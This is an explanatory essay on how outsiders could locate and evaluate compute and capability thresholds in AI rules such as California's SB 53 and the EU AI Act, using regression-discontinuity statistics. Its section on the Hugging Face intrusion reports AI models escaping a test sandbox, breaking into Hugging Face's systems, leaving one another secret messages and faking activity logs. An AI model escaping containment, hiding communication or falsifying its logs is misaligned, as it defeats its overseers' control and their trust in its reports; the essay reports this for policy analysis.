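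Some company triggers are numerical. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, called for a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last one. Anthropic published this threshold but not its models' effective compute, which is the running variable. Outsiders couldn't calculate it from the raw FLOP count alone, because it also adjusts for better algorithms.

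Google DeepMind and OpenAI also use other thresholds whose values aren't listed in their frameworks. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are scores on early tests that signal a model is approaching a critical level. OpenAI chooses scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. These are the company triggers that most resemble an undisclosed cutoff, because staff compare a score with a fixed number and change what they do next if the score crosses it. In 2025, for instance, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but hadn't reached the critical level.

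Numerical tests can also stop being informative. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its automated tests could no longer convincingly rule out that a model had this ability, so it also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought the model had crossed the threshold. Asking them was a reasonable way to decide, but it doesn't produce a score that an auditor could use as the running variable.

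Companies can also change what happens when a model reaches a threshold without changing the threshold itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An auditor who pooled models from before and after such a change would mix two treatments. Some labs are now discussing thresholds based on a more mechanical measure, how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) assesses this measure.

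### How the two cutoffs can separate

Developers can reach different compute totals for the same model, depending on what they include. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should include the compute they use to generate synthetic training data. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data.

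Suppose a developer spends 8×10²⁵ operations on the main training run, 1×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2×10²⁵ on generating training data. The total is 1.1×10²⁶, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, but it falls to 9×10²⁵ if the developer leaves out the data generation. Leaving it out effectively raises the cutoff for this model to 1.2×10²⁶ on the fuller count. The difference between the two sets of rules is documented, but not whether it has moved any real model across a threshold.

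The units also differ slightly, because California counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only the latter. Neither law gives less weight to low-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster. Developers also have to estimate their totals, and the Commission's guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent. If a developer reports a figure between about 7.7×10²⁴ and 1.4×10²⁵ in good faith, the true figure could therefore be on the other side of the AI Act's threshold.

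A cautious organization may add a safety margin and act before a model reaches the official cutoff. In the invented hazard gate, if the regulator's scores can be off by up to 4 points, it would have to review models scoring 66 or above to be sure of catching every model whose true score is at least 70.

Companies have documented treating models as having crossed a capability threshold, as a precaution, before confirming that they had. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models with dangerous biological or chemical capabilities. It said it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition. In both cases, the operative threshold was the point where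 the company could no longer rule out the capability, which a model reaches before the company can confirm it.

These decisions show that an auditor who looked for new safeguards only at the official level would look too high, though they don't expose a hidden rule, because they were public. A company might add a similar margin to a compute threshold, such as by treating models above 8×10²⁵ operations as subject to SB 53, but there is no documented case of that.

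The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP for extra duties and accept a developer's argument for an exception above that threshold. Using either power would change the share of models with extra duties on one side of the threshold. If the Commission designated a few models scattered between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the jump in that share at 10²⁵ would shrink but stay in the same place. If it routinely designated every model above 5×10²⁴, the operative cutoff would move there, though no public evidence suggests that it does this.

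Company frameworks also give decision-makers discretion over safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same model could then face stricter requirements in one month than in the next, for reasons unrelated to its score.

A regulator with limited staff might enforce a rule only against models well above the official threshold. Suppose the European AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, held dialogues with every developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP but opened formal cases only above 10²⁶. The operative cutoff would then be 10²⁵ for dialogue and 10²⁶ for formal enforcement. The preference for dialogue is documented, but a higher compute threshold for formal action is only a possibility. An auditor would have to choose whether to study dialogue or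 formal enforcement before estimating where it begins.

A company may voluntarily do below the legal threshold what the law requires only above it. Anthropic, for example, published long safety reports called system cards before any law required them. If companies publish the same report for every major model, the probability of publication doesn't jump at the legal threshold, so the compliance rate in the RD sense is zero even though every company obeys the law. An estimated cutoff for publication would then be meaningless, but the legal duty could still matter by preventing a company from stopping publication.

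### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and ran them in an isolated environment, where the only intended connection to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its production systems.

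Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that was not.

At the hearing, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The official could have meant the law's compute threshold or its definition of a reportable incident.

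SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups. The first two require a death or injury, one after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody reported such harm at Hugging Face. A loss of control that hurt no one is therefore outside the first three groups, even if the model took 10²⁷ operations to train.

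The last group is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The statute excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

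OpenAI arguably should have reported the incident under the fourth group, although the incident would also have to show the greater catastrophic risk. State officials had given their view before the investigation appeared. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident, which again suggests that reporting depends on the type of incident, not on compute.

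Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has offered a different explanation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), paraphrases him as saying that reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had left the incident outside regulation. He may be right, but he also said Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute of the models involved. The incident definition is therefore the established reason, and the compute threshold is a possible second one.

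The duty to report applies only if the model is above the compute threshold and the incident is serious enough. An auditor who finds no report can't tell which condition wasn't met, much less conclude that the state secretly applies a higher compute threshold. To find such a threshold, the auditor would need comparable incidents, all serious enough to report, involving models with different amounts of compute.

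The intrusion changed the politics. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, had asked the state to strengthen it. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from state agencies and a panel of experts, summarized in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It would also gain the power to limit AI that designs its own successors. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, adds that the state could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself.

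These are proposals for legislation, so the thresholds in SB 53 remain in force. Expanding incident reporting would address the condition that demonstrably mattered in July, but lowering the compute threshold alone would not. Independent testing could also help an auditor, because someone other than the developer might then hold the relevant scores. Even under the existing law, the boundary isn't entirely settled in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements SB 53.

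### McCandlish's disclosure about Claude

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward its threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that his figure includes both. The models he was describing therefore appear to be below California's threshold as the law counts it, although the treatment of synthetic data could still matter for any that are close to it.

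A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP isn't a frontier model under SB 53, so the law doesn't require a transparency report when Anthropic releases it, and an incident involving only that model wouldn't be reportable. If training took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the EU would still presume that the model poses systemic risk. The same Claude model could therefore fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not SB 53's frontier-model rules, even if everyone applied the official cutoffs.

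When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two values. He also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, since a fixed compute threshold will miss more capable models as algorithms improve.

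The disclosure also led an outside commenter, Vladimir Nesov, to revise his estimate. In a reply to backslashN, he wrote that he had guessed 3×10²⁶ operations for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series, three times the California threshold, but now thought that several of those models were below it. An auditor who had relied on his earlier figure would have wrongly classified those models as above the threshold.

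None of this reveals a secret cutoff. McCandlish described where models fall relative to a published line. He gave no compute figure for any individual model and didn't say that Anthropic changes its safeguards at some other amount of compute. Nesov thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10²⁶, but the word "most" in it doesn't identify the exceptions. Even with a complete list of which models are above the line, an auditor could test only whether treatment differs between the two groups. To locate a different trigger, say at 4×10²⁵, the auditor would need a compute figure for each model and a safeguard that only some of them have.

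## Could data on AI models reveal where a gate operates?

An outsider who wants to locate a compute gate needs a compute figure for each model. The research institute Epoch AI publishes such figures in a database of more than 3,500 models. Very few of those models are near the legal thresholds, and their figures are rough. These data might show approximately where a visible safeguard begins, but they can't show whether the safeguard makes models safer.

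### How many models are near the thresholds?

In June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It gave figures for 25 of them, and 14 of those were between 10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵. Nine models were within a factor of three below California's threshold of 10²⁶, and only one, Claude Opus 4, was within a factor of three above it. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably under 10²⁵ but couldn't rule out that they were over it.

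A later table from Epoch AI covers models with benchmark results, released up to June 2026. At least 25 of them, from ten developers, are within a factor of three below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so that side of the threshold is reasonably well populated. The models above 10²⁶ are Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, with estimates of 3.5, 3.8 and 5.0×10²⁶, all more than three times the Californian threshold. The table no longer gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.

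The release dates are a bigger problem than the counts. Those three models all came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Epoch has no compute figure for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The 2026 models with figures, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, are below 10²⁵. An auditor using public figures to study SB 53 would therefore have no treated models.

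Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as the conservative and aggressive cases for 2027. The 2026 table shows three, well short of the central projection, though the two counts aren't strictly comparable because the projection covers notable models and the table covers benchmarked ones.

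Some of the shortfall is probably real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, partly because it lacked spare chips and partly because reasoning training offered gains for less compute. McCandlish's statement about Claude is further evidence of a real shortfall. The rest may be due to missing data, since the count excludes any model without a published figure, however large.

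### What can a sample this small detect?

Suppose for now that every compute figure is exact and the auditor knows the cutoff. The auditor fits a straight line to the n models on each side, with equal weights, and compares the two lines at the cutoff. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome around those lines, then

standard error of the effect = σ × √(8/n)

An average of n models has variance σ²/n. The height of a fitted line at the edge of its window has four times that variance. The auditor subtracts one such height from another, and their variances add, which gives the factor of 8.

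Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5 percent significance level. That requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). If the auditor also has to search for the cutoff, Andrews's critical values raise the requirement to about 3.8 standard errors. The table gives the smallest detectable effect in standard deviations of the outcome.

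| Models on each side | Cutoff known | Cutoff found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,500 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The right-hand column is probably optimistic, because those critical values suit searches that use the whole sample rather than narrow windows.

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ has 14 models above it and 25 below, so the smallest detectable effect at a known cutoff is about 1.9 standard deviations. At 10²⁶, the auditor couldn't do the calculation, because the 2025 list has only one model just above the threshold and fitting a line takes at least two points.

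Two standard deviations is a very large effect for a safety rule. In the invented gate, review prevents 3 incidents and the standard deviation is also 3, so the effect is one standard deviation. An auditor with 15 models on each side of the cutoff would detect it only 28 percent of the time. An estimate would have to reach 4.3 incidents to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate would overstate the effect.

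Real effects may be much smaller. When Facebook deleted a comment, later interventions in the thread fell by 0.058 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at a known cutoff would take about 19,000 cases on each side, which is easy with comments but impossible with AI models. Even if there were 235 models above 10²⁶ by 2030, as in Epoch's central projection, and all of them were close to the threshold with as many just below it, the auditor could not detect an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

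Rare outcomes make an effect of review even harder to detect. Suppose one model in 20 causes a serious incident in its first year. The auditor would expect fewer than one incident among 15 unreviewed models, so finding none among 15 reviewed models would be very weak evidence that review works. Even if review prevented every such incident, the auditor would need about 600 models on each side of the cutoff to show it.

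Using outcomes to search for the cutoff works no better. Under the planning rule from Hansen's formula, an effect of one standard deviation locates the cutoff to within about 11 models on either side. The window from 10²⁵ to 3×10²⁵ contains 14 models, so this margin covers most of it.

### What do errors in the compute figures do?

Developers rarely publish training compute, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate it. Its *Estimation* describes two main methods. If the sizes of the model and its dataset are public, Epoch can calculate the number of operations, using the rule that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment it reads. If the hardware is known, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity that training typically uses, about 30 to 50 percent. When these details are scarce, Epoch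 can infer compute from benchmark scores.

Epoch checked the benchmark approach on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, took 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5×10²⁵, which would put it on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

Epoch labels each record by how uncertain its compute estimate is. A "Confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90 percent of the time, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. Because compute varies so widely, these errors are easiest to measure in log10 units, where 0.3 is a factor of two. If the errors follow a bell curve on this scale, the labels correspond to standard deviations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

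Now suppose a company safeguards every model whose true compute is above c and no others. If the true value scatters around the public estimate x with standard deviation s, the share of models with safeguards at that estimate is

share treated = Φ((log₁₀ x − log₁₀ c) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a gate at 10²⁵ and s = 0.3, the share is 10 percent at an estimate of 4.1×10²⁴, 50 percent at 10²⁵ and 90 percent at 2.4×10²⁵. The company's rule is perfectly sharp, but the public data contain no jump.

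| Epoch's label | Standard deviation in log10 | Range over which the treated share rises from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.3 | a factor of 6 |
| Likely | 0.6 | a factor of 35 |
| Speculative | 0.9 | a factor of 200 |

An auditor who ran an ordinary RD on the best of these data, using models within a factor of three of the gate, would find a jump of about 8 percentage points instead of 100. Within a factor of ten, the apparent jump would be 31 points, but only because a straight line fits the curve badly. The jump in the outcome would shrink in the same proportion. In the narrower window, an effect of two standard deviations would appear as 0.15 standard deviations, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,500 models on each side of the gate.

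The fuzzy formula doesn't solve this, because it corrects for a jump smaller than 100 points, and here the jump disappears as the window narrows. LoTTA, the Bayesian model of Kowalska and colleagues, would also be misleading, because it assumes a jump of at least 20 points.

The labels also show how little the public knows about which models are over a threshold. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 are "Likely" records and Grok 4 is "Speculative", so the 90 percent interval for each includes California's threshold of 10²⁶. On these figures, each has only about an 80 percent chance of being above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a "Likely" record at 9.7×10²⁴, has close to an even chance of being above the EU's threshold. The labels may somewhat overstate the uncertainty about compute, since Epoch bases each one on whichever it knows least about among compute, model size and dataset size.

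The caution seems mostly warranted, given how estimates have been revised. Epoch's 2025 estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute was 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate is now six times higher, which puts the model above the Californian threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch used Anthropic's comments about cost to estimate a range of 1.1×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which spans almost exactly the gap between the two legal thresholds. Transformer reports that some people think xAI has completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, though other estimates are closer to 10²⁶.

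Some of the errors are systematic. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so a recent model's benchmark scores make it look larger than it is. Epoch left Gemini 2.0 Pro without a figure for this reason. It also warns researchers not to use benchmark-based estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because that would compare the scores with themselves. An auditor who used these estimates to study scores on a test of dangerous capabilities would risk a similar mistake.

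Epoch's figures don't match the legal definition either. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately from its main training figure, while SB 53 includes it in the total. This used to matter little, but Transformer reports that training after the initial stage is becoming comparable in cost to the initial stage. If both used the same amount of compute, the legal total would be twice the initial figure.

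### What if the auditor had the developers' own figures?

A regulator may have better numbers than the public, but those numbers come from the companies it regulates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of them has an independent technical way to check that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

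Self-reported figures could still be better than accurate ones for locating the gate. If the European Commission applies its rules to models reported above 10²⁵, the reported number is the running variable, and treatment jumps at the cutoff in the reported data even if every report is wrong. Researchers studying the Chilean schools likewise needed the score that officials had used. An auditor should therefore ask the regulator for the figures it acted on, because more accurate estimates would blur the jump.

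The effect is harder to trust, because a developer can choose how to count and may choose the method that keeps a model below the threshold. Honest errors are mostly harmless, because they put borderline models on one side or the other more or less by chance.

Developers have plenty of room for that choice. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists activities that a narrow count could leave out, including preparing the dataset, training a larger model for the final one to learn from, and training versions that the developer later discards. It gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3. Some uncertainty is also unavoidable, because a developer who buys training data generated by another company's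 closed model usually won't know how much compute that model used.

Independent measurement is possible in principle. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as ready to use now, though they don't cover chips that a developer owns or add up work spread across several providers. NVIDIA's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and users could tamper with them. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

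### Are the models separate cases?

The power calculation treats each model as independent evidence, but many models aren't independent. In Epoch's 2026 table, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 all have the same compute figure, 4.4×10²⁴. In its forecast, Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Casper and colleagues note that two models from the same base will often behave alike, so a flaw in one is probably in the other too.

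Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If each developer has m models, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two models from the same developer, then

effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 25 releases just below 10²⁵ came from ten developers, an average of 2.5 each. If the correlation between releases from the same developer is 0.5, the 25 provide as much information as about 14 independent models. If safeguards are entirely a matter of company policy, the correlation approaches 1 and the 25 provide only as much information as ten.

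The ten models near 10²⁶ in the 2025 list came from five developers, and four of the models were Anthropic's. Comparing models across that threshold would therefore largely mean comparing companies. An auditor could remove company differences by comparing models only within each developer, but this requires developers with several models on each side of the threshold, and the list has none.

### Which rule, and which year?

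Even if the auditor overcame all this and found that incidents fell sharply at 10²⁵, the drop would be the combined effect of several duties that begin there under the AI Act. The laws of California, New York and Illinois overlap at 10²⁶, so an auditor couldn't attribute a drop there to Illinois's third-party audits, for example, when the other duties start at the same point. The American laws' revenue test complicates this further.

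Pooling models from different years would give a larger sample, but the kinds of models near a fixed threshold change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest models go from a third of a threshold to three times it in about 16 months. After that, new models near the threshold are smaller than the largest models of the time and often come from other developers.

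The capability that a given amount of training compute produces also changes from year to year. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took less than half as much and scores 150, the same as GPT-5. An auditor who compared these models across the EU threshold might conclude that crossing it makes a model much less capable, when the difference comes from three years of better methods.

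Adjusting for the release date would help, but the auditor would have to estimate the trend from the same few dozen models. The thresholds may also change, and any change would split the sample again. Ansari points out that the AI Act allows updates to its threshold without setting a formula for them, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

### Are capability scores any better?

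Capability scores have an advantage because outsiders can measure them by testing a released model, instead of guessing a number that the developer keeps secret. Many leading models also have similar scores, so an auditor would have enough cases near a cutoff.

Models with similar scores are hard to put in order. If a gate were at 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at least 13 models would be within two points of it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But each score has an uncertainty interval about ten points wide, and all 13 intervals include 155. Some of that uncertainty may be common to all the models and so wouldn't affect their order. Even so, the auditor couldn't say with much confidence which of them were above the gate.

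Companies also base their gates on their own tests of particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, rather than on a public index, and they publish only some of the results. An outsider who ran a similar test would get a different score, partly because scores depend on how the tester runs the model. For example, Epoch's table has separate entries for Claude Opus 4.6 with no reasoning and with reasoning limits from 32,000 to 120,000 tokens (word fragments). An auditor would need to know which setting the company used for its decision.

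Short tests make scores noisier and coarser. On a test with 40 tasks, every score is a multiple of 2.5 percent. If the gate is at 50 percent, the nearest score below it is 47.5 percent, and testing more models would not produce any scores in between. The auditor has to assume that the trend continues across the gap.

Chance matters more, because a model that solves half of such tasks on average will score anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent on most sets of 40. This randomness helps if the auditor has the company's recorded scores, since luck then largely decides which borderline models pass, as it did with the CD4 counts. But if the auditor has to repeat the test with 40 new tasks, the share of models with safeguards would rise from 10 to 90 percent over nearly 30 percentage points of the auditor's score, and the jump would disappear, as it does with estimated compute.

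The auditor also has the same number of models whichever score they use. Capability scores might place more of those models near a gate, but not hundreds.

### Can an auditor still locate the gate?

If the auditor can see which models have the safeguard, locating the cutoff is more realistic, because the auditor no longer needs to detect a change in a noisy outcome. With exact compute figures and a sharp rule, the auditor could place the cutoff between two models with neighbouring compute values.

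With rough figures, the auditor can use probit regression, which fits the smooth curve described earlier, and take the curve's midpoint as the cutoff. Suppose there are 30 models for every tenfold range of compute, with independent errors whose typical size the auditor knows. The estimated cutoff will be within a factor of about 1.4 of the true one 95 percent of the time if all the records are "Confident", and within a factor of about 1.6 if they are all "Likely". An auditor could therefore distinguish a gate at 10²⁵ from one at 10²⁶ or 3×10²⁵, but not from one at 8×10²⁴.

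Errors that affect every model alike are more dangerous, because a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Suppose later stages of training double each model's compute, and the public figures omit those stages. A company that applies its safeguards at exactly 10²⁶, counted as the law requires, would then appear to apply them at 5×10²⁵. The auditor would wrongly report a hidden threshold stricter than the legal one.

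The safeguard also has to be one that some models lack, such as inclusion on the EU's list of models with systemic risk. A safety report that companies publish for every major model would not work. Even one model's presence on or absence from the EU list could be informative if its compute figure is good enough. Llama 3.1 405B's figure of 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP is rated "Confident", so its absence from the list would be worth asking the Commission about. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's absence would not justify a question, because its true figure could easily be on either side of the threshold.

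An auditor with confidential access to one company could do better, since the company's own records would remove most of the measurement error. The auditor would then be limited by how many models the company trains. If each new model uses three times the compute of the last, the records would locate the gate only to within a factor of three. A handful of models would also be far too few to measure the safeguard's effect.

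## What fails when labs choose their side of the threshold?

A company that knows exactly how much compute each of its models has used can choose which side of a compute threshold each one falls on. If it stops a training run just short of that threshold, or adjusts a model until it scores just under a hazard threshold, the models on the two sides may differ in much more than their treatment. These differences would bias the comparison even with thousands of models.

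Suppose that 100 models are due to score just below 70 in the invented hazard gate and another 100 just above it. A quarter of the developers in each group are careless. Without review, their models would average 18 incidents and the others 10, so each group would average 12. If the careless developers whose models are due to score above 70 all get them below it, 75 models remain above the line and 125 are below. The reviewed models now all come from careful developers, and review lowers their average from 10 incidents to 7. The unreviewed models average 13.2. Review therefore seems to prevent 6.2 incidents per model, about twice its true effect of 3.

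The bias can also run the other way. Avoiding a threshold may take money and skill, such as engineers who can match a larger model's performance with less compute, and companies that have both may also be better at preventing incidents. If, without review, models from the quarter who sort would average 6 incidents and the rest 14, the reviewed models average 11 and the unreviewed ones 10.8, so review seems to do nothing. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of developer sorts can't tell which of these errors to expect.

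### Imprecise influence and precise control

Most developers would try to influence a score that mattered to them, but RD can still work as long as none of them controls it precisely. The economist David Lee drew this distinction in 2008, using elections as his example. Candidates can win votes by spending more money, but in a very close race they can't determine the last few hundred. Porter and Yu build their method on the same idea.

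Suppose a developer aims for a hazard score of 69, but chance shifts the result with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model will score below 70 about 69 percent of the time, so the developer has influence over the outcome. Within a tenth of a point of the cutoff, though, the model is only about 2.5 percent more likely to land below than above. Other developers' models are also almost equally likely to land on either side, whatever score they aim for, if the band is narrow enough. The mix of developers is then nearly the same on both sides, and which side a borderline model lands on is almost random.

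Let U stand for everything the auditor can't observe about a developer, such as its caution. The condition is that f(x | U), the density of scores for developers of type U, doesn't jump at the cutoff. By Bayes' rule, f(U | x), the mix of types at each score, doesn't jump there either.

Developers gain precise control over which side of the threshold a model falls on when they can see a result before it counts. A model that averages 71 over many tests has a 31 percent chance of scoring below a threshold of 70 on any one of them. If the developer can run the test five times and report the lowest score, the chance rises to 84 percent. Although each run is as noisy as before, the developer's choice of score now largely determines the model's side of the threshold.

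Training compute is easier to control than a test score, because a developer can count operations during training and stop at any total. Errors in public compute estimates don't make assignment near the threshold random, because they arise after the developer has chosen a side. In the South African case, random variation in CD4 counts affected which patients were eligible.

### What sorting leaves in the data

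Porter and Yu work out how average outcomes should behave at the cutoff. They use "selection" to mean attempts to influence the score without controlling it precisely.

| | No selection | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment effect | No jump and no kink | Kink only |
| Treatment effect | Jump only | Jump and kink |

The kink appears because developers who aim for one side of the cutoff change the mix of models near it. For instance, the share of models from careless developers might rise steadily as scores approach 70 from below, then fall past 70. Incidents would rise and fall with that share, without a sudden drop.

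The table leaves out precise control, which can produce a jump in outcomes even when the treatment has no effect. In the example with careless developers, the reviewed models would still average 10 incidents and the unreviewed ones 13.2 even if review did nothing. A jump in the number of models at the threshold is a warning sign, and Porter and Yu treat it as sufficient evidence of precise control.

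The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. Review might help some models and harm others, leaving no jump in the average, and the forces that create a kink can cancel out. A kink proves selection only under Porter and Yu's assumptions, including that the treatment shifts a case's outcome by the same amount at every score. If review prevented more incidents in more hazardous models, the slope would change at 70 even if every developer had ignored the threshold.

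Porter and Yu suggest testing first for a jump in outcomes and then, if there is none, for a kink. Both tests use the statistic described earlier, with different amounts of smoothing.

### Who knows the cutoff?

Developers can't sort precisely around a cutoff they don't know, so secrecy makes the estimated effect more trustworthy, although it also makes the cutoff harder for an auditor to find.

| | The auditor knows the cutoff | The auditor doesn't know it |
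|---|---|---|
| Developers know it | The auditor can check for sorting at the right place | Bunching may reveal the cutoff, but it spoils the effect estimate |
| Developers don't know it | The best case for measuring the effect | The auditor has to search, but precise sorting is unlikely |

A regulator that wanted a sound evaluation of a secret threshold could therefore disclose it only to the auditor. But developers can learn the threshold from how the regulator applies it. A developer whose models escaped review at 66 and 69 but not at 71 can infer, as an auditor would, that the cutoff lies between 69 and 71. Developers that share their results will find it sooner.

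Most AI thresholds lack the protection against sorting that an unknown cutoff provides. Legislatures publish theirs. A company can hide an internal threshold from outsiders, but the staff who train and test its models will know the value unless the company withholds it from them too. An undisclosed company threshold therefore differs from an undisclosed scholarship cutoff, because the people who could sort around it know where it is.

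Bunching shows where developers believe the cutoff is, which may not be the cutoff in use. Suppose again that a regulator publishes 70 but its staff act on 74. If developers trust the published figure, models will bunch below 70, even though crossing it changes nothing, and spread smoothly across 74. An auditor who concluded from the bunching that staff act on 70 would be wrong, although a comparison at 74 could still be sound because nobody had sorted around it. If developers have learned about 74, models will bunch just below 74, and the auditor would have good reason to question the published figure.

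### Moving the gate instead of the score

A lab that sets its own gate can also leave a model's score alone and change the cutoff after seeing the score. If a model scores 71 and the gate is at 70, the lab can raise the gate to 72 and release the model without review.

The lab doesn't manipulate the scores, so a check for bunching at 70 would find nothing wrong. The lab instead changes which models get reviewed. Suppose ten models score just below 70 and average 12 incidents. Ten more score just above 70 and would also average 12 without review, but five come from well-guarded products that average 8 and five from riskier ones that average 16. The lab raises the threshold to 72 for the well-guarded five and reviews only the riskier five, whose average falls to 13.

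An auditor who knows that the original gate was 70 can still get the right answer. The ten models above 70 average 10.5 incidents, 1.5 fewer than those below. Half of the models above 70 had a review, so the fuzzy formula gives −1.5 ÷ 0.5 = −3, the correct effect. The raised gates count as ordinary exceptions to the rule.

An auditor who uses the final gates would put 15 models below the line, averaging 10.7 incidents, and five above it, averaging 13. Review would then seem to cause 2.3 extra incidents per model. The 15-to-five split is a warning sign, because the models' distances from the final gates bunch below the line even though their scores don't bunch. If a developer moves its score instead of its gate, the auditor can't get the right answer by going back to the original gate, because the score no longer shows where the model would have been without the move.

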